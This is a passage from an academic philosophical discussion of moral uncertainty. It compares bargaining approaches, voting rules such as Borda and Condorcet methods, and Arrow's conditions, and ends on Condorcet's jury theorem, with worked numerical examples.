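They also argue that the parliament finds compromises that maximizing expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories:

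| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness never selects C, whatever her credences or the exchange rate between the theories. C's expected score is always 40 per cent of the sum of A's and B's, which is less than the higher of the two. Newberry and Ord see this as a fault, since A and B are each barely acceptable on one theory.

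But their own delegates would reject C as well, if they judge lotteries by expected choiceworthiness. With 50 delegates on each side, a lottery between A and B is worth 5 to every delegate. If C instead scored 7 on both theories, the delegates would agree on it whenever each theory had between 30 and 70 per cent of the seats. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects C over the same range, provided that a unit on one theory counts the same as a unit on the other.

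The methods give different results when the units change. If we multiply the second theory's numbers by ten, B has an expected score of 50 and the improved C has 38.5, so B now maximizes expected choiceworthiness. The delegates' deal stays the same, because each delegate compares it with the lottery on her own theory's scale. The parliament's advantage is therefore that it doesn't need a common unit, not that it is especially good at finding compromises.

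### Splitting a donation

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from a case in which many people want a more literal compromise. A donor intends to give away her fortune. On one moral theory, she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and on another, she should support local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second, and each theory rates a dollar to its favoured cause as five times as choiceworthy as a dollar to the other.

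If she gives *d* per cent of the money to deworming, the choiceworthiness of her donations is:

- on the deworming theory, 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d
- on the soup-kitchen theory, d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d

If the units are comparable, the expected choiceworthiness is 0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d. This rises with every dollar moved to deworming, so she should give everything to deworming, which scores 340. A 60/40 split scores only 308.

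Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money 60/40 anyway. Under their principle of *Proportionality*, someone with x per cent credence in a theory should use x per cent of her resources as that theory recommends. They quote the remark about the best compromise in support, although MacAskill's own preferred method would give the soup kitchens nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already found a way to derive such splits. They drop the voting and treat the theories purely as bargainers, using a solution that John Nash published in 1950. It needs a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. For each option, take the gain over the disagreement point on each theory, raise it to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiply the results:

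(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ is the option's choiceworthiness on the first theory, d₁ is the disagreement point on that theory, and p₁ is the credence in it. The option with the highest product wins. Changing a theory's units multiplies every option's product by the same number, so it can't change the winner. Dividing a theory into two near-identical versions also makes no difference, because their exponents add up to the original one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt wanted to see whether bargaining could avoid sensitivity to units, which is a problem for maximizing expected choiceworthiness, and sensitivity to how theories are divided, which is a problem for My Favourite Theory.

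The disagreement point for siblings is a matter of fact, because if they can't agree, the house stays empty or the dispute goes to court. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that there is no such fact about theories, since the bargaining is "only metaphorical". They suggest several candidates, including the worst available result according to each theory, a lottery weighted by credence, and doing nothing. They would choose whichever point gives satisfactory advice overall.

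The choice of disagreement point changes how the donor should split her money. If it is the worst available result on each theory, the gains are 4d and 400 − 4d, and the product is highest at the proportional split, d = 60. If disagreement instead means she donates nothing, which scores zero on both theories, the best split is 65/35. If her credence in the deworming theory rises to 90 per cent, the first disagreement point gives a 90/10 split, while the second sends everything to deworming. The soup-kitchen theory also gives deworming some value, so on that theory even a donation spent entirely on deworming is better than donating nothing.

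Lloyd finds another odd result of Nash's solution. Suppose a donor has 60 per cent credence in a theory that is averse to risk in a particular way, and failure to agree leads to a lottery. The solution then gives that theory's cause only about half the money. It is hard to see why a cause should get less money because the theory behind it favours caution, even though a nervous person may well accept less to avoid a breakdown in negotiations.

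### Theories as property owners

Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a share of the donor's money in proportion to the donor's credence in that theory. If the representatives make no deal, each spends her own share, and this outcome is the disagreement point. The 60/40 split then requires no bargaining, because neither representative would gain from a contract.

Contracts matter when the representatives would otherwise undo each other's work. Suppose a donor gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception. On each theory, spending all the money on the favoured programme is worth 10, on the opposite programme −10 and on malaria nets 3. If each representative spends half the money on their own programme, the effects cancel out and the result is worth zero on both theories.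 So they agree to spend everything on nets, which is worth 3 on both.

The advice seems right, but it doesn't require bargaining, since maximizing expected choiceworthiness also selects the nets with these numbers. Again, the methods differ only in how they treat the units of each theory's scores. If we multiply the anti-natalist scores by ten, contraception has an expected score of 45 and the nets have 16.5, but the representatives still choose the nets.

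When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket instead of money. Suppose a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory gives all the animals equal status, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. If the two theories have equal credence, a lottery would save an average of 5 giraffes and 10 canaries, so both representatives prefer blocking neither shaft to holding the lottery.

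Sometimes the representatives can't make a deal. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires her to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent in a theory that forbids it. Taken literally, the lottery gives her a 10 per cent chance of having to push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery would most probably select. But without a deal, this amounts to My Favourite Option, and it ignores how much is at stake. The result would be the same at 51 to 49, even if the decision were catastrophic under the 49 per cent theory and trivial under the other.

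Bargaining can account for stakes if the representatives trade across several decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is torn equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the extinction work, while common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If she treats the decisions separately, under Nash's solution she flips a coin for each. If she treats them together, each representative gives way on the decision it cares less about, so she lets the two die and funds the extinction work.

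Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the advice depends on an arbitrary choice about which decisions to group together. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny's options are the plans she can decide on now, which include plans covering both decisions. This reply works for Jenny, but someone who faced the same two choices a month apart, without foreseeing the second, would get different advice for no moral reason.

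The bigger question is why the representatives should own anything. Siblings own shares of a house because a will left it to them. A theory has no such claim, though Lloyd describes its endowment as its "fair share". The principle of equal say doesn't justify endowments either, because a theory's influence can depend only on its credence without the donor splitting her money. In the donation case, the two theories are mirror images, so variance voting gives them equally large differences between the options and sends all the money to deworming.

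### Bargaining with the weather

People deciding whether to carry an umbrella consider how likely rain is, how unpleasant it would be to get wet and how much trouble the umbrella is to carry. They don't treat rain and no rain as parties that have to reach a compromise. If moral uncertainty is like uncertainty about the weather, there is no reason to give moral theories delegates or property rights.

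The objection is sharper if a donor has no moral doubts but is unsure which charity works better. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that a dollar does five times as much good if it goes to deworming, and 40 per cent confident of the reverse. As before, a 60/40 split scores 308, while giving everything to deworming scores 340. Splitting the money would give up expected benefits to people just so that each hypothesis gets a fair share.

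Lloyd accepts that splitting is often a mistake when the uncertainty is factual. For example, investors who are offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors who are offered four stock funds and one bond fund put four fifths into stocks. Lloyd considers this irrational on its face, so he needs to explain why splitting in response to moral uncertainty is different.

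One possible answer is that the parties are only a device for finding plausible advice. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, called the parliament "a kind of metaphor" that he didn't think was literally correct. This answers the complaint that theories have no interests, but anyone who gives this answer can no longer defend a recommendation as a fair bargain and must show that it is plausible on other grounds. The device also has adjustable parts, such as the disagreement point and the grouping of decisions. If its designers adjust these until the advice looks right, the advice is little evidence for the device.

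A better answer is that moral theories may lack the common unit that the weather case has. The same person gets wet or carries the umbrella, and she can compare the two annoyances. Where moral theories lack a common unit, there is good reason to want a method that doesn't depend on units. Nash's solution is one such method, but so is variance voting, which involves no bargaining.

The answer also doesn't work if units are comparable across theories. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories, and then comes to think that everything at stake on one of them matters a hundred times as much as she had thought. On Lloyd's view, this should make no difference to what she does. He avoids the problem by making the strong claim that no one can compare units across theories. MacAskill and colleagues point out that we seem to understand the claim that someone used to think stealing from big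 corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. Lloyd agrees that the claim makes sense but doesn't think it compares choiceworthiness across theories.

Lloyd also argues that factual risks average out but moral ones don't. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die will almost certainly do best by maximizing expected value each time, but if a moral theory is false, it is false in every decision. Yet many factual risks don't average out either. Whether deworming pills improve children's lives is a single fact that affects every donation to deworming, and donors still don't treat the hypotheses about it as parties to a negotiation.

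That leaves the intuition that the morally uncertain donor should split her money. Kaczmarek and colleagues think a theory should explain this intuition, and note that philanthropists use something like Proportionality to distribute billions of dollars. Lloyd adds that his own intuition for splitting under moral uncertainty holds up much better on reflection than any inclination to split under factual uncertainty.

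This is some evidence, but it has other explanations. Plant (2022) points out in *Wheeling and dealing* that a donor with no moral uncertainty may also split her money if the first dollars to each cause do more good than later ones. The philanthropic practice is also a poor test, because the grant-maker Open Philanthropy divided its money among "worldviews" that mixed moral and factual beliefs.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest a more revealing test, in which both theories value each extra dollar as much as the last. Nash's solution then rates splitting the money 60/40 and flipping a weighted coin for all of it as equally good. They doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin, which suggests that Nash's solution doesn't explain why splitting appeals to them. Kaczmarek and colleagues' proposal handles this case better, because its representatives split the money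 unless a contract would benefit both. But it gets this result by giving the representatives shares to begin with.

Proportional shares limit *fanaticism*, which is perhaps their most attractive feature. Fanaticism occurs when a very unlikely theory controls a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Plant imagines someone who has almost no credence in a religion according to which a donation could save a soul from eternal damnation. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness might require her to give everything to the missionaries. Under proportional shares, if her credence were 0.1 per cent, she would give them $10 out of $10,000.

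But people worry about fanaticism in factual cases too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes almost all her time and money to helping them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Whether insects can suffer looks like a question of fact, and she could face this problem even if she were certain of a single moral theory. Bargaining between moral theories can't help her unless hypotheses about insects are also treated as parties, and then it is hard to see why hypotheses about rain shouldn't be.

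## Which requirements on elections still have a reason behind them

Social choice theorists usually compare voting rules by proving which ones meet a list of requirements for a good rule. MacAskill and colleagues defend the Borda rule partly in this way. But many of the standard reasons for these requirements concern what voters are owed or how they might vote strategically, and those reasons don't apply when the voters are moral theories. Reasons that concern what is probably true may matter more than they do in an election.

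### Weights, lies and ballot papers

When the voters are theories, their votes are weighted by credence, so anonymity should hold only between theories with equal credence. If two such theories exchange evaluations, the result should stay the same, because the decision-maker has no more reason to trust an evaluation from one than from the other.

Voters can also lie. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Jason has to hire one of three applicants. A is a single mother with no other job prospects, B is the best qualified, and C is a young black man from a poor background who could find work elsewhere.

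| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of virtue theory | 30% | A>B>C |
| A form of non-consequentialism | 30% | B>C>A |
| A form of consequentialism | 40% | C>A>B |

Under the Borda rule, C wins with 110 points, against 100 for A and 90 for B. If three groups of people held these views, the virtue theorists could get a better result by reporting B>A>C. B would then win with 120 points, against 110 for C and 70 for A, so Jason would hire their second choice instead of their last.

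Voting theorists often prefer *Condorcet methods*, which select the option that beats every other in pairwise contests whenever there is one, partly because these methods give voters few opportunities to gain by lying about their rankings. MacAskill and colleagues give this reason no weight, because there is no gap between a theory's stated ranking and its true one. Jason, for example, knows how virtue theory ranks the applicants. So the Borda rule's vulnerability to lying, a serious weakness in elections, doesn't matter here.

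Jason can still cheat, for example by persuading himself that virtue theory favours the applicant he likes. No voting rule can prevent this, because he fills in all the ballots. Designers can also reintroduce strategic voting. In one method from *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a separate software agent represents each theory and has a fixed number of votes to use over a series of decisions. An agent whose theory only slightly favours an action may use all its votes on it, which hides how little is at stake. The paper's other method uses each theory's evaluations directly, which leaves no room for exaggeration.

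Elections also give every voter the same kind of ballot paper. An official can tell someone with intense preferences to rank the candidates like everybody else. But a decision-maker can't make Kant's ethics specify how much better one option is than another, and using the amounts that utilitarianism supplies isn't unfair to Kant's ethics. MacAskill and colleagues consider this difference between theories and voters more important than the difference in weights.

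The variety may be greater than they allow for. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that an extreme libertarian theory might only sort options into permissible and impermissible. Another theory might recognise infinite values, or rank one kind of value above any amount of another. Tarsney considers three responses: adding structure to the simpler theories, ignoring the extra structure of the richer ones, and aggregating in several stages. He tentatively defends the last as the least bad.

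Ignoring how wrong an option would be can lead to a bad choice. In another case from the 2020 book, Susan is evenly torn about whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters morally. Her first option is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and her second is the reverse. Her third is slightly wrong either way. If she considers only whether each option is permissible, the third looks worst, because she is certain that it is wrong. Yet it is the only one with no risk of being extremely wrong. In an election, equality among voters might justify ignoring how strongly they feel, but Susan has no such reason to ignore how wrong each option would be.

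### Arrow's conditions

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn several rankings into one. If there are at least three options, no such rule meets all four of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of the voters' rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter ranks x above y, the resulting ranking does too.
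- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the resulting order of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes him as saying that they express "the doctrines of citizens' sovereignty and rationality in a very general form". Moral theories aren't citizens, so anyone who treats them as voters needs to know how much of the case for each condition rests on rationality alone.

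**Pareto.** Among people, the reason for this condition is that a collective choice should reflect what the members want. Among theories the reason is stronger. If every theory in which Alice has credence ranks x above y, she is certain that x is better, and to choose y would be to choose what she knows is worse. (This assumes that the theories on her list take up all her credence. If she reserves 5 per cent for theories nobody has thought of, she is only nearly certain.)

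Gustafsson's objection to several voting rules in effect applies a Pareto condition to plans. He imagines someone with equal credence in two theories who is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one or the other to 60 per cent. She will then choose between a risky action, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe action, worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule all select the risky action, since the theory with 60 per cent credence ranks it first.

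But whichever theory is true, there is only a 60 per cent chance that the paper will favour it. On each theory, always taking the risky action is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe action is worth 4. She can see before reading the paper that her rule will lead her to follow the plan that is worse on both theories. This argument doesn't involve comparing amounts across theories.

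In response to an earlier argument of this kind, MacAskill and colleagues say that it is a separate question whether a decision-maker should look ahead and choose the best sequence of actions. Looking ahead would help here. Of the four possible plans, always taking the safe action is second best on both theories, so it wins if she applies the Borda rule to the plans before reading the paper. But after reading it, she has to stick to that plan even though the same rule, applied to the choice in front of her, favours the risky action.

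**Non-dictatorship.** A dictator overrides other people who have as good a claim to be heard. Someone who always follows utilitarianism wrongs no other theory, so if she is making a mistake, it must be because utilitarianism is too likely to be false. Julia has a good reason not to follow her favourite theory, since it has only 35 per cent of her credence and the other theories all rank its first choice last. That reason weakens as her credence in the theory rises.

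The Borda rule also allows dictators if they are credible enough. With three options, a theory with more than two thirds of the credence always determines the order of any two options it ranks differently. It puts at least one point between them, and the other theories can put at most two points between them in the opposite direction. Because points are weighted by credence, theories that share less than a third of it can't outweigh the dominant one. This seems fine if the theories supply only rankings. But if they also specify how much better one option is than another, the difference may be large enough on even an unlikely theory that it should affect the result.

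Philosophers of science have discussed a similar case. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists choose between theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that many ways of weighing these criteria are equally rational. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the rival theories. If Arrow's conditions apply, no method of weighing the criteria is acceptable, so Kuhn was wrong to think there were many.

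One way out would be to let one criterion be a dictator. A strict empiricist might hold that the theory that fits the data better should always win, with simplicity used only to break ties. Okasha's main objection is that data contain errors, so a theory that fits them perfectly fits the errors too. The case against a dictator among criteria, as among moral theories, is therefore that following it is a poor way to find the truth, not that it is unfair to the others.

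The **independence** condition has at least two justifications when the voters are people. One is that it prevents a kind of lie. When the virtue theorists lied about Jason's applicants, they swapped A and B in their ranking but kept B above C. Their lie moved B ahead of C in the result, which the condition forbids. This justification doesn't apply to theories if they can't lie.

The other justification is that third options seem irrelevant to how two options compare. This one survives, and Alice's case shows why. If she can only buy the dinner or four bed nets, the dinner wins under the Borda rule by 60 points to 40. Then she notices that she could also buy three nets and throw away the rest of the money. Both of her views rank this below buying four nets, but the demanding view ranks it above the dinner:

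| View | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 40% | Four nets > three nets > dinner |
| Lenient | 60% | Dinner > four nets > three nets |

Four nets now get 40 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 140 points, and the dinner gets 60 × 2 = 120. So Alice should buy four nets because of a wasteful option she would never choose.

A defender of the Borda rule could argue that how voters rank a third candidate is evidence of how strongly they prefer one of the other two. Someone who places a candidate between two others may well see a larger gap between those two. But a merely ordinal theory only ranks options, so it has no such gaps, and if a theory does have them, the decision-maker can use their sizes directly. The Borda rule's sensitivity to third options is therefore harder to defend for theories than for voters.

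MacAskill and colleagues try to limit the problem by giving each option a size. They then score an option by the total size of the options ranked above and below it, so that near-duplicates don't count twice. This may not be enough in Alice's case. If the two nets options are each half the size of the dinner option, four nets still win, by 0.3 to 0.2.

Some dependence on third options is hard to avoid, though. Jason's case contains a cycle, in which A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Whoever wins when all three apply would lose to one of the others if the third withdrew. Any rule that decides between two options by the greater credence has this problem. But Alice's case has no such cycle. The dinner beats each of the other options by 60 to 40, so every Condorcet method would select it with or without the wasteful option.

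### Voters who could not have voted otherwise

The remaining condition, unrestricted domain, makes sense for people because they can have almost any preferences, and they need a voting rule before anyone knows what those preferences are. Okasha thought it was just as reasonable for scientific criteria. Michael Morreau disagreed. He argued that if Copernicus's astronomy is simpler than Ptolemy's, it is necessarily simpler, so nobody needs a rule that can handle the opposite ranking. But the two theories could have ranked differently on fit with the data, because the data could have been different.

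The restriction can be severe. *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau 2013) describes a toy model with seven scientific theories and two criteria. An unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 can occur in the model.

Moral theories are like simplicity in this respect. Utilitarianism ranks conviction above acquittal in Julia's case because an acquittal would cause a deadly riot. Without the crowd outside, it would rank acquittal higher, but that acquittal would be a different option because it would have different consequences. A theory that ranked the same fully described options differently would be a different theory.

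Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts Morreau's criticism but replies that an impossibility can also arise on a smaller domain. He reports a partial result by John Weymark for two criteria, one with a fixed ranking and one whose ranking can vary. If neither criterion produces ties, some rule meets Arrow's other conditions, but among any three alternatives, one criterion alone decides at least one pair.

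Morreau also proves a version of Arrow's theorem for what he calls rich domains. Their variety comes from the different ways the criteria rank different alternatives, even if each criterion's ranking of any given alternatives is fixed. A morally uncertain person faces this kind of variety. Her theories' rankings of Julia's three verdicts are fixed, but she will face many decisions over her lifetime, and the theories may disagree in a different pattern each time.

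If she wants one rule for all these decisions, she could require it to treat two pairs of options alike whenever her theories rank them alike. The choice between the dinner and the nets, which would protect eight children from malaria, would then have to go the same way as a choice about a late birthday card if her two views divided in the same way on both. That is reasonable if her theories only rank options. If they also include how much better one option is than another, the requirement would make her ignore that information.

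Okasha prefers to avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using more information. Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule uses only rankings, and Sen showed that the impossibility can disappear when the rule can also use amounts that are comparable between voters. For example, Bayesian statisticians can rank hypotheses by multiplying each one's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis. If these two factors are treated as the voters, the method satisfies counterparts of Arrow's conditions.

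Such comparisons don't always need a common unit. Okasha explains that if two criteria each have a true zero and no negative values, one can compare a percentage gain on one with a percentage loss on the other. But few moral theories are likely to have a true zero of choiceworthiness. Stegenga, in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that using more information is a convincing solution even for scientific criteria, and Okasha agrees that it works only in some cases. So Arrow's theorem remains a constraint when theories supply only rankings. In that case, there is good reason to keep the Pareto condition and much less reason to insist on the other three.

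### What happens when a theory gains credence

The main argument of MacAskill and colleagues against Condorcet methods relies on a requirement that isn't on Arrow's list, the *Twin Condition*. This condition requires that if a voter joins an election with exactly the same preferences as someone already voting, her ballot doesn't make the result worse by her own standards. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method violates it in some elections.

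The corresponding requirement for theories is *Updating Consistency*. Suppose a person becomes more confident in a theory and reduces her credence in all the others proportionally. If that theory ranks x above y, and x was more appropriate than y before the change, x must still be more appropriate afterwards.

To show how a Condorcet method can fail, MacAskill and colleagues imagine Jane, a military commander who must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), proceed moderately armed (C), or arm her soldiers heavily (D). She has credence in five theories, and then hears new arguments for the last of them:

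| Theory | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A>B>C>D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| Partialist consequentialism | D>A>B>C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D>A>C>B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | B>C>D>A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | C>D>B>A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

Jane uses the *Simpson–Kramer method*, a Condorcet method that selects the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. For example, theories with 10/16 of her initial credence rank C above D and theories with 6/16 rank D above C, so D loses to C by 4/16. The worst defeats are:

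| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6/16, to D | 10/20, to D |
| B | 6/16, to A | 2/20, to A and to D |
| C | 8/16, to B | 4/20, to B |
| D | 4/16, to C | 8/20, to C |

The winner changes from D to B, although the theory that gained credence ranks D above B. (A footnote in the book gives C's later defeat as 5/20 and attributes D's to B, but these slips don't affect the winner.)

When the voters are people, a rule that behaves like this gives some of them a reason to stay at home, and it can make a citizen's ballot count against her own interests. Neither objection applies to theories, but a better one is that Jane chose D when B was more likely to be the better of the two, then switched to B when the new arguments made D more likely to be better. Those arguments raised the probability that D is better than B from 7/16 (about 44 per cent) to 11/20 (55 per cent).

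A defender of the method could reply that the new arguments also count against D, because they raise the probability that C is better than D from 62.5 to 70 per cent. That might explain why Jane should abandon D, but not why she should choose B, which the newly supported theory ranks below both C and D. B wins because its worst defeat was against A, and the new arguments shrink that defeat by supporting a theory that ranks A last.

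The case for Updating Consistency under moral uncertainty is therefore stronger than the case for the Twin Condition in elections. Updating Consistency also matters more often, since people revise their moral beliefs all the time. But it applies only when the other theories keep their relative credences. A real argument for thoroughgoing non-consequentialism would probably change these by making the moderate version more credible too.

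The Borda rule always satisfies the requirement. Extra credence in a theory adds more points to the options it ranks higher, so an option that already leads a lower-ranked one will stay ahead of it. In Jane's case, the Borda winner changes from A, the newly supported theory's last choice, to D, its second choice. The final scores are 32 for D, 31 for C, 30 for B and 27 for A.

My Favourite Option also satisfies Updating Consistency, however, so the condition doesn't single out the Borda rule. Under My Favourite Theory, too, the choice can't move to an option that is worse by the standards of the theory that gained credence, because either that theory becomes the favourite and its first choice wins, or the choice stays the same. MacAskill and colleagues reject both rules on other grounds and need a further condition, Cancellation, to arrive at the Borda rule.

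Condorcet methods and the Borda rule each fail a requirement that makes sense for theories. Jane's strange result took five theories and four options, while Alice's case needed only two views and a wasteful option. Someone who expects cases like Alice's more often could reasonably prefer a Condorcet method, even though MacAskill and colleagues treat Updating Consistency as non-negotiable.

### One theory or several

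An election official can count voters and check that nobody votes twice, but there may be no natural way to count moral theories. Sophie's case showed that My Favourite Theory can change its recommendation when someone divides utilitarianism into two versions that agree about the decision at hand. A voting rule for theories should not be sensitive to such divisions, though elections hardly need this requirement.

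Gustafsson and Olle Torpman suggested counting two theories as versions of the same one only if the decision-maker is certain that she will never face a situation in which their prescriptions differ. This makes the counting less arbitrary, but it divides theories very finely. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who is choosing between a larger total benefit with an unequal distribution and a slightly smaller one with an equal distribution. She has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ in how much extra weight they give to the worse off. On all 98, the equal distribution is better. Yet under My Favourite Theory, she should follow utilitarianism, because she has more credence in it than in any single version of prioritarianism.

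Gustafsson replies with a dilemma. If the objection assumes that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which can lead to cycles. In choices between two of Jason's applicants, for example, My Favourite Option favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone with such preferences might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the applicant she started with. If the objection instead assumes that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it.

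The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. The versions of prioritarianism belong together for Tracy's decision because they agree about it, but they may disagree about the next one. My Favourite Theory needs a grouping that works for every decision. If Tracy regroups theories each time according to which option they favour, she is in effect using My Favourite Option. The risk of cycles counts against that rule, but it seems a less serious problem than acting against 98 per cent of her credence when she has no information about stakes.

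Rules that add up the credence behind each ranking don't have Tracy's problem. Splitting a theory into versions that rank the present options the same way doesn't change any Borda score or pairwise margin, so the Borda rule and the Simpson–Kramer method share this advantage with My Favourite Option.

The advantage depends, though, on dividing a theory's credence among its versions. Suppose someone gives equal credence to utilitarianism and two rivals, then splits utilitarianism into two versions and gives all four theories equal credence. Utilitarianism's total share rises from a third to a half. None of these rules can correct this, because the mistake is in the credences themselves.

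Scientific criteria have no credences to divide when one criterion is split in two. Copernicus's theory used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's, but according to Kuhn it took just as much work to calculate where the planets would be. Okasha therefore suggests splitting simplicity into two criteria, and acknowledges that this makes the problem of weighing them worse. If each criterion has one vote, the split gives simplicity two votes.

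Credence determines how much combined weight two versions of a moral theory should have, but not whether their agreement is evidence that they are right. Two versions of utilitarianism, for example, share most of their assumptions and would often be wrong together.

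## Jury theorems and whether theories resemble jurors

An *epistemic justification of voting* defends a voting rule on the ground that it tends to find the correct answer. It seems to suit moral theories well, because it doesn't require the voters to have claims or interests. Suppose a chemist has three thermometers and ignores the one that disagrees with the other two. She does this because she thinks two thermometers are less likely to have failed in the same way than one is to have failed. If moral theories are like thermometers in this respect, Alice and Julia have a reason to count them even though nobody can wrong a theory.

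List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe a long dispute between democrats who want political outcomes to be right and those who want them to be fair. Epistemic democrats think that one option is best whatever procedure people use, and that voting is a good way to find it. The purest procedural democrats think an outcome is right only because the proper procedure produced it. Both camps favour majority rule when there are two options. May's theorem provides a procedural argument for it, and a theorem about juries provides an epistemic one.

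### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the idea in 1785, although according to Lahno, in *Challenging the Majority Rule*, Duncan Black was the first to state the theorem explicitly, in 1958. It concerns a jury that must choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct, and it has two assumptions:

- *Competence*: each juror has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct verdict, and *p* is greater than one half.
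- *Independence*: whether one juror is correct makes no difference to the probability that another is.

Given these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be correct in a larger jury than in a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. For an odd number of jurors *n*, the probability is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over each k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly k jurors are correct.

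Suppose each juror has a competence of 0.6. With three jurors, the chance that all are correct is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority has about a 0.65 chance of being correct. List and Goodin calculate that this rises to 0.75 with 11 jurors and 0.98 with 101. *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2022) gives a figure of 0.846 for 25 jurors.

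The jurors behave like repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The bias may not show in a few tosses, but in a long series the proportion of correct votes settles near 0.6, which is a majority. If the bias is towards error, the majority of a large jury will usually be wrong. With a competence of 0.4, a jury of 101 is correct only about 2 per cent of the time, so its members would do far better to let one of them decide.

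Real jurors differ in ability. Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Condorcet*, credit Nitzan and Paroush, and Shapley and Grofman, with working out how much weight each juror should have when their abilities are known:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the juror is right. If both verdicts were equally likely before the vote, the odds on a verdict afterwards are the product of the odds for the jurors who support it, divided by the product of the odds for the jurors who oppose it. Logarithms turn this multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, which is why a weighted vote gives the best answer.

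In Mulligan's hospital, the specialist's 85 per cent chance of being right amounts to odds of 5.67 to 1, and each junior doctor's 70 per cent to odds of 2.33 to 1. If both juniors disagree with the specialist, their combined odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, slightly lower than the specialist's, so the group should still follow the specialist. If a third junior joined them, the group should follow the juniors instead. A doctor who was right exactly half the time would get no weight, and one who did worse would get negative weight, because her support for a treatment would be a reason to avoid it.

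List and Goodin extend the theorem to more than two options under *plurality rule*, where the option with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. Each voter must be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, but her chance of being correct can be well below one half. For example, if each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.4 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins outright 41 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 61 per cent with 51 and 97 per cent with 1,001. List and Goodin also find that with more than about 50 voters, plurality rule selects the correct option almost as often as the Borda rule and Condorcet methods, which other theorists had defended as ways to estimate a correct answer from voters' full rankings of the options.

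If moral theories were like these voters, Julia could do very well by consulting enough of them. Her credence is split almost evenly among her three options, but with a thousand independent voters, even a small advantage for the correct option would often give it the most votes.

### Verdicts that carry no news

A jury theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this the central philosophical commitment of such theorems, and many critics doubt that political questions have such an answer. The requirement is easier to meet under moral uncertainty, because someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct already supposes that one of them might be. The answer could also rest on moral facts that a society constructed before the vote, so she needn't be a moral realist.

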